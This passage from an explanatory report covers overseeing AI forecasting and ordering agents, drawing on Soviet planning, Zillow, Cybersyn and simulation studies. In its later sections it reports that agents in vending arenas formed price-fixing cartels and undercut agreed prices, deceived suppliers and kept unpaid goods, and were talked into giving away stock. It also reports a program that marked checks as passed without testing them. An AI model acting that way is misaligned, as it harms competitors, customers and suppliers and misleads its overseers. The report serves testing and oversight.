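| Month | Boxes ordered per day | Average recorded sales | Average forecast error in the shop's records | Boxes short on a busy day |
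|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 1.25 | 37.5 |

A manager who looked only at forecast error would think the software was learning well. Shops normally order more than they expect to sell, which slows or prevents this decline. In this example, 20 extra boxes a day would be enough.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese online grocer Dingdong, measured the effect in three months of data from 898 stores. After restocking at 6 a.m., fewer than 2 percent of products were out of stock, but by 8 p.m. 26 percent were. Products also ran out more often when discounts were deep or when rain led people to shop online, so the missing sales were not a random sample. The researchers estimated what customers would have bought while each product was unavailable, then trained forecasts on the corrected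 figures. Uncorrected forecasts underestimated demand by 7.37 percent. The correction removed almost all of this bias and made predictions 2.73 percent more accurate.

Nobody can observe what customers would have bought if a sold-out product had been in stock, so the researchers tested their method by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock and checking how well the method recovered them. The test is sensible, but it may not account for customers who bought raspberries because strawberries had sold out, which makes demand for raspberries look too high. The 7.37 percent figure also comes from one company selling fresh food and may not apply elsewhere.

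Here a retailer has an advantage over Gosplan, because it can record when each shelf was empty. Wang and colleagues found no earlier public retail dataset with this information, which suggests an overseer should ask whether the company's own data include it.

### When people respond to the system

A model can describe behavior correctly until a company starts acting on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adjust to the change. This is known as the Lucas critique. Soviet factories had shown the same effect when they kept slack to protect next year's allowance of materials. In another article translated by JPRS, the Soviet economist Danilov-Danilyan wrote that economic systems evolve "sometimes under the influence of their reflection in the human mind", and that no formal model could fully capture this.

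For example, a shop normally sells 100 heaters a week. Once a year it cuts the price for a week and sells 160. Software trained on these records estimates that a price cut adds 60 sales, so it recommends one every fourth week and predicts 460 sales over four weeks. Customers learn to wait for the next price cut. The shop sells 80 heaters in each of the three ordinary weeks and 160 in the fourth. The total is 400, the same as in four weeks without a price cut, but the shop earns less because it sold 160 of them at the lower price.

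Past data could not have revealed this, because the shop had never held regular sales. The overseer can instead introduce the new policy in randomly chosen shops and compare their total sales with those of the other shops. The trial needs to run long enough for customers to notice the policy, since a one-week trial would only have confirmed the mistake.

### Zillow's houses

The American property company Zillow used forecasting software to buy houses, which it planned to renovate and resell. The business had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. Zillow wanted to keep its results per house within 2 percentage points of its goal. Instead, they swung by about 12 points between the second quarter of 2021 and the fourth, when it expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent.

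Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. In November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter, and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. Its chief executive said that house prices had been far less predictable than the company anticipated.

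The pandemic had first frozen the housing market and then pushed prices up at an unprecedented rate, so the software had little comparable history to learn from. The housing economist Ali Wolf said "COVID broke our models" in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021). Fortune (2021) suggested that Zillow may have expected the surge in demand to continue. In a Bank of America sample of Zillow's houses cited by Fortune, the company had first asked an average of 5 percent more than it paid, then cut its asking prices by about 6 percent. The bank expected an average loss of 2 percent.

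The more pessimistic forecast was wrong too. In February 2022, Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reported that the company was selling its remaining houses faster, and on better terms, than it had projected. The $304 million was based on a forecast of resale prices, so it does not show how much Zillow ultimately lost on those houses.

An unusual market may not be the whole explanation. Suppose software values houses correctly on average, but half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. A test on past sales would not reveal the problem, because it would include houses whose owners would have refused the low offers. Zillow blamed unpredictable prices, and it is unclear how much this selection effect contributed. Zillow's 2021 software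 is weak evidence of how well current AI would forecast prices, but a newer model could face the same selection effect. An overseer should check forecast errors separately for the deals that the other side accepted.

### A simulated planner that never lost

Simulations can supply cases that history lacks, but their results depend on what the programmers build into them. Fernández Salguero examined a program that compares a central planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. The second market has steadier prices and larger reserves. The program scores each system by its "loss", a weighted total of eleven harms, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution.

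| Simulated economies | Planner's average loss | First market's average loss | Second market's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in every economy and with every set of weights tried. A search for disruptions that would make it lose found none, but the search covered only 18 steps in each of five types of economy.

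Fernández Salguero found that the design gave the planner large advantages. The program assigned 140 firms to the 150 industries at random, which left 61 industries in a typical economy without a firm, and no new firm could enter them. The planner could produce in every industry and had a rule for raising the supply of essential goods. Unmet demand for those goods was one of the main harms in the score. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8 percent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 percent under the first market. The comparison shows the value of a priority rule, but a market with emergency reserves or rationing could have had one too. The program also set the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner did.

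The program also erred, more subtly, by comparing the planner's total output with final demand without subtracting what industries had used up. By that standard, the steel plan in the earlier example would look excellent because its output of 175 far exceeds the final demand of 100, although only 92 would reach final users. One simplification helped the markets, since their firms did not have to buy the inputs they needed, but Fernández Salguero judges that the design as a whole strongly favored the planner.

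Running more simulations could not correct this, because every simulated economy contained the same advantages. Four of the five held-out economies were also of types used in training. The program reported passing all 44 of its own checks, but its code marked some of them as passed without testing them.

A company that compares AI with its purchasing staff can easily make the same mistake. If the AI may order from any supplier while the staff must use an approved list, the trial may measure only the disadvantage of using the list. The company should give both sides the same information, suppliers and budget. After the developers finish the AI, someone who did not build it should choose some of the test cases.

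### Testing the model

Engineers usually test a forecasting model on data they kept out of its training. They should hold back whole periods instead of scattered days, since a model trained on Monday's and Wednesday's data can often predict Tuesday's. Some of these periods should be unusual. Fernández Salguero recommends choosing a historical crisis, freezing the data just before it began and predicting what followed. For example, a grocer could train a model on sales up to February 2020 and use it to forecast sales for that spring. The forecasts will probably be poor, but the overseer will learn how large the errors get and how quickly they shrink as new data arrive.

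The strawberry forecasts need a different test, because the shop's held-back records contain the same error as its training data. The overseer could overstock a few randomly chosen shops for a month and score the forecasts there. Some fruit would spoil, but the company would find out how much its customers wanted. Dropping the days when the shop sold out would not fix the records, because those were the busy days.

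Sensitivity analysis changes a model's assumptions one at a time to see which ones matter. In the steel and machinery plan, one test is to assume that each coefficient in turn should have been a fifth higher, while output stays as planned.

| Coefficient | In the plan | True value | Shortfall for final users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel used to make steel | 0.2 | 0.24 | 7 percent of the steel |
| Steel used to make machinery | 0.3 | 0.36 | 8 percent of the steel |
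| Machinery used to make steel | 0.4 | 0.48 | 28 percent of the machinery |
| Machinery used to make machinery | 0.1 | 0.12 | 5 percent of the machinery |

With time to measure only one coefficient in the factories, the overseer should choose the machinery used in making steel.

Optimized plans need this test even more, because a small change in the data can produce a completely different plan. Danilov-Danilyan observed that the best solutions were not very stable in most practical cases. In the coat factory, if a coat is worth 3.4 points and a blanket 5, the best plan is 30 coats and 20 blankets. If a coat's value falls to 3.3, the best plan is 40 blankets and no coats. At either value, the total values of the two plans differ by at most 2 points out of about 200. An overseer who also asks for the second-best plan can often choose the one that is easier to carry out.

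The overseer should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as ordering what the shop sold on the same day last week. Soviet planners had a similar rule, which extended past figures at an expected rate of growth. The forecasts in Wang and colleagues' work include a basic method that averages past days with similar weather and promotions. The rule must have the same data as the model. If only the model is given next week's discounts, its advantage may come from that information, which staff could have used without the model.

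People who know the production process can find errors that these tests miss. A foreman who saw 0.30 for the steel in a machine could have said that it was too low. But the foreman might have overstated the figure to get a generous allowance, so the overseer should also ask somebody from another plant, or weigh the steel. AI forecasting models are harder to check this way because they may have millions of internal numbers, none of which corresponds to the steel in a machine. Reviewers can examine the results instead, for example by having warehouse staff go through a week of proposed orders and explain which ones they would refuse and why.

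ASPR's developers eventually put planners and computer specialists in joint working groups, which Shcherbinkin and Urinson considered a success. But the developers still had no settled way to resolve disagreements between departments.

Reviewers also need to check whether anyone uses the model after the trial ends. Kushnirsky's team drew up a schedule of more than 5,000 operations for preparing the Ukrainian plan. The planners gradually fell behind it, and it soon lost its value. Kushnirsky still received a document certifying that the experiment had succeeded, but the Ukrainian Gosplan never used the method again. A few months after a successful trial, an overseer should check whether staff are working from the model's figures or from their own spreadsheet.

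## Testing AI agents before they place real orders

An overseer can check a forecast against last year's sales, but an agent that places orders is harder to check because each order changes the stock and deliveries it has to deal with later. So researchers let agents run simulated companies and measure what their decisions cost. Many of these experiments use a version of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s.

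### From 8 cases to 84

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the beer game. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to brew. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a customer a case costs a dollar. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

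Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks, then 8 a week. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gives the usual starting position, in which each company has 12 cases in stock and 4 in each incoming delivery. Suppose each player orders enough to replace what customers just ordered and bring stock back to 12, counting unfilled orders as negative stock.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
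|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 56 | 84 | 68 |

Customers never buy more than 8 cases a week, but by week 8 the distributor is ordering 84. When all this beer arrives, the companies will have far too much and will stop ordering. This is called the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shops up to factories.

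The players mistakenly ignore the supply line, the beer they have ordered but not yet received. A retailer that counted it would order 20 cases in week 5: 8 to replace sales, 4 to refill the shelf, and 8 because the two deliveries on their way contain 4 cases each instead of 8. Even this careful retailer would raise its order by 16 cases when sales rose by 4, but from then on it would order 8 a week.

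Economists recognize four classic causes of the bullwhip effect. Companies treat a change in orders as a lasting change in demand, as the careful retailer did. They order in batches, so a shop that sells 8 cases a week may order 32 once a month. They stock up when prices fall. And when goods are scarce, they order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of the order, as Soviet factory managers routinely did. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed all four causes. The swings persisted, partly because people still gave too little weight to the supply line.

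### Cheaper than students, but unpredictable

Long and colleagues put a language model in charge of each company and compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. The best AI configuration had a spending limit and gave every agent data on what customers were buying. Its costs averaged $652 over 20 weeks, 80 percent less than the students' average of $3,207.

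The students' average is a weak benchmark because several very bad results raise it, even though it excludes one group that ran up costs of $208,920. The median cost among the remaining 11 groups was $1,735. The best AI configuration incurred costs 62 percent below that median, while GPT-5 mini without any help incurred $2,142. It is also unclear which small model ranked first, because Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed results.

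The agents were also inconsistent. Each model played a 25-week game 30 times with the same instructions and the same customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52 percent |

These differences between runs grew from the retailer up to the factory, and from early weeks to later ones. Long and colleagues call this growth the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within one game, whereas the agent bullwhip concerns how the same company's order in the same week varies across many games. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents' own decisions caused it.

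A simplified model shows how small differences grow. Suppose each agent's target for its stock varies randomly with a standard deviation of one case. The variance of orders at the *k*th company in the chain is then at least

2 × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k*−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the weight the agent's forecast gives to the latest order, and *θ* is the number of weeks of demand the agent tries to cover. If *λ* is 0.2 and *θ* is 3, then Γ is 2.6, and the standard deviation of orders is at least 1.4 cases at the retailer and 7.5 at the factory.

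A common remedy for random answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per decision, and neither made the runs more alike. They argue that the models lack a sound ordering rule, overreact to shortages and neglect orders that haven't arrived yet, so more answers repeat the same poor reasoning. Repeating a mistake would not by itself make runs differ, but overreaction makes small differences grow from week to week. Using the most frequent answer would therefore have to remove nearly all of those differences to make the runs alike.

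### Spending caps, shared data and training

A guardrail is a fixed rule that blocks an agent's actions beyond a limit. Long and colleagues tested one by giving each agent a budget it could not exceed. In a separate test, they told every agent what customers were buying that week. The table gives the change in average cost over 20 weeks.

| Model | With a budget cap | With current customer demand |
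|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −39 percent | −38 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | −25 percent | −18 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −41 percent | −25 percent |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3 percent | −7 percent |

The cap helped Qwen much more in the 25-week game, where it cut the average cost by 22 percent and the cost of the worst run by 45 percent, and reduced the variation between runs from 26 to 12 percent of the average. Long and colleagues set this cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company would have to estimate demand, and if demand tripled, the cap would block orders needed to meet it.

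More information did not always help. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its swings cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and deliveries often made the swings worse, although similar data had helped people in Croson and Donohue's experiments. Rewording the goal also raised the best model's cost from $728 to $1,236 in Long and colleagues' detailed results, although they call its effect on advanced models negligible.

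Reinforcement learning brought the largest improvement. The researchers had Qwen play batches of games with invented demand, then adjusted the model so that it was more likely to make decisions that led to lower costs. On the standard game, its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. Adding a cap to the trained model helped only slightly more.

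Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs produced worse results than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But their successful version also scored each decision by the agent's own later costs, so the advantage may have come from pooling all four companies' experience in one model. In either case, independent firms would have to share records they usually keep private, which Soviet ministries refused to do even within one state.

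### The same game, played again

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a similar chain of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Each game lasted 12 periods, and customers left without buying when stock ran out. In half the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The study also ran the same games with two scripted policies. One passed on exactly the order it received, and the other used a textbook formula to keep stock near a target.

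Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means orders varied more than demand. The models' average ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. Much of this variation came from batching. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions, then placed large orders, although ordering often cost nothing extra. When there was no fire, the policy that passed orders along had ratios of about 1 and still met all customer demand.

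Amar then reran the GPT-6 Luna games with identical instructions and customer demand. These are the supplier's results in the games with a fire.

| Demand sequence | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The first sequence gave a result 17 times as high on the second run as on the first. The fire made almost no difference to the factory's swings in the first round, but appeared to multiply them by about six in the second.

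When a model returned no usable answer in the first round, the software recorded an order of zero and a broken rule, as if the model had made that decision. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions and 8 of Luna's. A length limit cut some answers short, and Luna exceeded its provider's limit on requests per minute. Raising the length limit did not fully solve the problem, because DeepSeek sometimes used all the available length on hidden reasoning without giving an order.

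Once Amar separated these failures, each model had at most 7 real rule violations in 288 decisions, and nearly all were orders the company could not afford. No agent proposed a side deal involving money on the public message board. This is weak evidence of honesty because the game had no way to transfer money, a keyword search selected the messages for review, and the agents knew that the software recorded violations.

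### A storm warning that raised costs

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested four newer models in a supply chain whose importer received goods through a port. On day 11, a warning gave a 50 percent chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days. On day 15, an update either raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30 percent. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had to place them by day 12 for them to arrive before a closure on day 17.

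Customers bought 4 units a day on average, so the expected loss of supply was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. The best scripted policy added only half of that to its target stock, and only at the importer. The table gives results over ten demand sequences.

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the scripted policy | Effect of the warning on expected cost | Share of the supply line taken into account |
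|---|---|---|---|
| Best scripted policy | | −7.8 | All |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 percent | +17.0 | 69 to 90 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16 percent | +26.3 | 47 to 80 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44 percent | +61.9 | 52 to 84 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77 percent | +169.4 | At most 27 percent |

The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten sequences, but the results for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, this drained the importer's stock. Sonnet's importer also ordered more while the port was closed, when nothing could arrive. False alarms accounted for 44 to 90 percent of the losses, so a test with only real closures would have missed much of the problem.

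In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand, so these chains showed no bullwhip effect. Their costs were also lower than those of a formula based on how people had played the Beer Game. Newer models may therefore not produce the strong bullwhip effect seen in Amar's games. But although these four did well in ordinary weeks, they were not prepared for a warning.

### Running a shop for a year

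Longer simulations test whether an agent can keep a business going. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its vending machine, declared the business closed and sent emails protesting the continued fees. Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

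These balances show progress, but not whether a simple program could have earned more. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Each model ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. A program using standard stock formulas finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program.

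The agents' logs contain mistakes that a final balance would not show. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that was not selling, although it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an impossible delivery plan, then proposed the same plan five days later.

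In real shops, agents also face customers who try to trick them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office (Willison, *Project Vend*, 2025). According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money, partly because customers exploited discounts. The second went better, but the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles at the same time, so nobody knows which change helped. At the Wall Street Journal, journalists talked another agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

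### Agents that fix prices

Andon Labs also runs an "arena" where several models operate vending machines at the same location. In a game described by Reece (2026), the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others agreed. If 90 buyers were split equally among three machines, each machine would make a profit of $19.50 at the agreed price. A machine that attracted all 90 by charging a cent less would make $57.60.

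Collusion varied by model in 2026. Futurism reported that a Claude model had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 then formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law but later moved toward it.

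The September tests, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), were more encouraging on prices because none of the three models colluded. However, the three competed in only four arena games, which is too few to rule out collusion. All three also deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

The instructions may also encourage bad behavior. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety reporting, the arena's instructions for an earlier model threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. A company that rewards agents only for profit could create similar pressure. But agents may keep prices high without such pressure, or even without exchanging messages. Amar cites earlier studies in which both simpler learning programs and language models learned to collude when setting prices. An overseer should therefore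 read agents' messages and also compare their prices with those in a competitive market.

### Designing the test

The number of runs matters most, because a few runs can miss a rare disaster. If one run in 20 ends badly, three runs have a 14 percent chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 59 runs, the same number as in the audit example. Estimating the average cost to within about 10 percent takes roughly 26 runs for a model whose costs vary as little as Qwen's, and 78 for one whose costs vary as much as GPT-5 mini's.

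Testing with small models is cheap, and Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar. Shi and colleagues' figures imply fees of about $240 per GPT-6.1 Sol run, or about $14,000 for 59 runs. A large retailer could easily lose more than that on one bad order.

The overseer should decide in advance how large a loss the company can accept, then compare both the average run and the worst runs with that figure. A scripted policy should be tested with the same demand, information and limits as the agent. If the agent saves 5 percent on average but occasionally costs three times as much as the script, most companies should keep the script.

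Some test runs should include a fire at a supplier, a sudden rise in demand, a false alarm or a period of losses. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) found that simulated businesses run by agents often went bankrupt, and that pressure to recover losses could lead the agents to choose different tools, sometimes harmful ones. The same runs should test the spending cap, because a cap that prevents panic buying may also prevent the company from responding to a real surge in demand.

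The log should separately record the orders the agent chose, the orders a guardrail blocked, the requests that failed, and what the software did instead. For a shop that sells food every day, repeating the last normal order would usually be a safer default than ordering nothing, though not during a recall. The overseer should repeat the whole test whenever somebody changes the model or the instructions, because rewording one goal raised the best model's costs by 70 percent.

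### From simulated to real orders

A good result in the Beer Game may partly reflect what a model has read about it, since textbooks have discussed the game for decades. Long and colleagues named the game in their instructions, while Joo and colleagues left the name out to avoid this problem. Both studies gave all four companies the same model. Real supply chains mix different models, older software and people, and they carry products that can replace one another. None of the three supply-chain studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and Joo and colleagues ran theirs at a low reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

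The simulations may also make the work look easier than it is. In the supply-chain games, stock counts were always correct and no customers tried to get free goods. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a newspaper report that a real store was losing money in the same month that Andon Labs published GPT-6 Sol's strong simulated results.

An agent that passes in simulation should first propose orders for real products while staff continue to place their own. This exposes absurd orders and failed requests at little risk, but it doesn't show how suppliers would respond to the agent or how its mistakes would build up. To test this, the company can let the agent buy a few randomly chosen products under a tight spending cap and compare the results with those for similar products that staff still manage, as Amazon did in its early trials.

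## Deciding which decisions reach a person

Once an agent has passed its trials and places thousands of orders a day, its overseers can't read them all, so they have to decide which ones a person will look at. A common method is exception reporting, in which software compares each reading with an expected value and shows people only the readings that differ too much. Chile's Cybersyn project tried this on a large part of the country's industry.

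### A government with too many factories

By the end of 1971, President Salvador Allende's government had taken over Chile's largest mining companies and 68 other firms. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) reports that fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's original list, and that workers sometimes seized factories. The state development corporation, CORFO, had to supervise all these firms through newly appointed managers, some of whom owed their posts to a political party. Economic statistics arrived about six months late.

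Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in CORFO's third-highest post, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer modeled organizations on the human nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. He thought a factory should likewise handle its own daily problems and report to its superiors only those it could not solve. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) gives a less flattering account, in which a small, ambitious faction used the chaos of the factory seizures to strengthen its position in the government.

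### From the factory to the operations room

Engineers first visited each factory and drew a flowchart of its work. *Frictions* (2023), an archival study, describes their method using a 102-page manual by a team member. The engineers treated each part of the factory as a closed box, measured what flowed between the boxes and looked for bottlenecks. They then expressed the important flows as a share of capacity. If a weaving shed could make 10,000 meters of cloth a day and made 8,000, its index was 0.8. By Medina's count, they kept about five indicators per plant. They also tracked the share of workers absent as a sign of "social unease".

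Every factory needed its own flowchart, and the choice of indicators depended partly on the engineer's judgment. Beer wanted few indicators because he thought managers would lose control if they had too many figures. The project also had little computing power, since Chile had 57 computers in 1971 and Cybersyn could use only one.

Factories sent their figures by telex, a network for sending typed messages, to Santiago, where a program called Cyberstride compared them with a forecast. Cyberstride produced its first results in March 1972. Its forecasting was Bayesian, meaning that the program updated the probability of each possible explanation as new figures arrived.

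Suppose the weaving shed's index drops from its usual 0.8 to 0.6. If nothing lasting has changed, a reading this low has a 1 percent chance of occurring on any given day. If the shed has a lasting fault, the chance is 50 percent. Before the reading, the probability of a lasting fault was 1 percent. Afterward, it is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34 percent

A second low reading the next day raises the probability of a real change to 96 percent. Cyberstride covered more possibilities than these two, including gradual trends, but it distinguished one bad day from a real change in the same way.

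A warning was supposed to go first to the factory's manager, who had a set time to fix the problem. If the manager failed, the warning went to the CORFO committee for that industry, then to CORFO's general management, and finally to senior officials in the operations room. Beer called setting this recovery time "designing freedom", because a longer time gave the factory more independence. The right length depends on how soon help would have to start. If a mill will run out of dye in four days and CORFO needs three days to find more, the manager can have only one day to solve the problem.

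### What actually ran

The working system differed from this design at almost every step.

| Part | Plan | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Figures in "real time" | One transmission a day, with reports a few days old |
| Warnings | Factory manager first | CORFO knew at once |
| Operations room | A center for urgent decisions | A prototype with hand-drawn slides, never in regular use |
| Economic simulator | Testing policies in advance | Experiments only |

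Accounts disagree about how many factories took part. Project notes examined by Medina show a plan to include 30 firms by August 1972. Medina also cites Allende's figure for May 1973 of 26.7 percent of nationalized industry, or more than 100 firms. According to a blog post, *Bayesian Socialist Algocracy in 1970s Chile*, engineers fully connected only about twenty. These may be counts of different things, since a factory could have a telex machine long before it had a flowchart and indicators. More than 100 is plausible for the telex network, but it is unclear how many factories Cyberstride monitored regularly.

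The number of telex machines is also disputed. Medina writes that the team found 400 unused ones in storage at the national telecommunications company. *Frictions* concludes that the team never found that many, citing a count from April 1973, when the company had only 265 machines in total, 50 of them in stock, and the postal company had another 182 in stock. The count dates from more than a year after the supposed discovery, when many machines would have been in factories, so it weakens Medina's account but doesn't quite disprove it.

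The evidence on delays is more consistent. The team's first computer was so busy that results took more than 48 hours, so the team moved to another. Espejo (2022) recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that data and reports arrived with a "few days of delay", which the team called "almost real time". Espejo, who directed the project, had no reason to exaggerate the delay. Reports this old could show that a mill's output had been falling for a week, but often came too late to prevent a stoppage. Shalizi concluded from Medina's research that Cyberstride failed at detecting problems early. The statistical method was sound enough that engineers in Uruguay later used it, on better computers, to track economic indicators for the president's office.

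The recovery time was the weakest part because it depended on staff choosing to wait. Telexes quoted in Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) show that staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending results straight to CORFO without telling the factory. In both accounts, CORFO knew before the manager had time to fix the problem. A company today can have its software hold back the message to the level above until the recovery time ends, and record anyone who looks at the results before then.

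The operations room had seven chairs with large buttons that officials could press without knowing how to type. Its screens showed slides of charts that designers had to draw by hand, so officials could not get an answer to a new question immediately. Espejo concedes that the room displayed a lot of information but offered few ways to send decisions out. An alert to a retailer's staff should include a way to act on it, such as a button that holds the order.

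### The strike of October 1972

When the truck owners went on strike, Flores set up command centers for transport, energy, food supplies and other sectors, connected by telex to the presidential palace. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Factories reported that they were running out of fuel, and officials looked for supplies, a truck and an open road. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network helped coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers. Silva also valued the written record, which let officials go back and correct mistakes.

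Cyberstride seems to have played no part in this. Shalizi points out that the officials did not need the operations room either, and that telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended after Allende brought senior military officers into the cabinet. Contrary to some popular accounts, the telex network did not break the strike, but it probably gave the government more time and a stronger position in the negotiations.

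Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 percent. Edwards used a model of twenty sectors to estimate how much each should have lost, and found that the government's four priority sectors did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. But about one in ten random choices of four sectors would have produced at least as large a gap between those sectors and the rest. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so it cannot all be attributed to the telex network. Food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, got no measurable protection.

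The strike also shows a limit of exception reporting. None of a factory's roughly five indicators could show that strikers had blocked a road, so people had to describe the problem in their own words to somebody who could help. Warehouse staff need the same option today, because an alarm system can only detect what its designers thought to measure.

Direct contact between factories might also have helped, but Álvarez and Gutiérrez report in *El proyecto Cybersyn* that it remained very poor. They blame technical limits and, even more, a design and culture that favored communication up and down the hierarchy.

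### Freedom for factories or control from Santiago

Allende told Beer that the system had to be decentralized and involve workers. Beer agreed, and later argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent a working life in it. Espejo recalls that engineers agreed on the indicators with managers and workers. But Tomás Kohn, the engineer responsible for modeling the textile industry, told Medina that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers. Kohn had complained in 1973 that he had not met one manager really motivated by the project's central idea. Most workers never learned what the system could do. Kohn's account is more convincing than Espejo's because it includes a complaint from the time and reflects badly on his own team.

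The Chilean opposition saw Cybersyn as surveillance. In January 1973 the magazine *Ercilla* called it Mr. Beer's "Big Brother", and another magazine, *Qué Pasa*, said the government was controlling Chileans by computer. *New Scientist* in Britain published similar criticism. Beer replied that warning higher management limited a factory's freedom, but that staying silent could endanger the whole system. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa then invited Beer to build similar systems, which suggests they saw the same potential as the critics.

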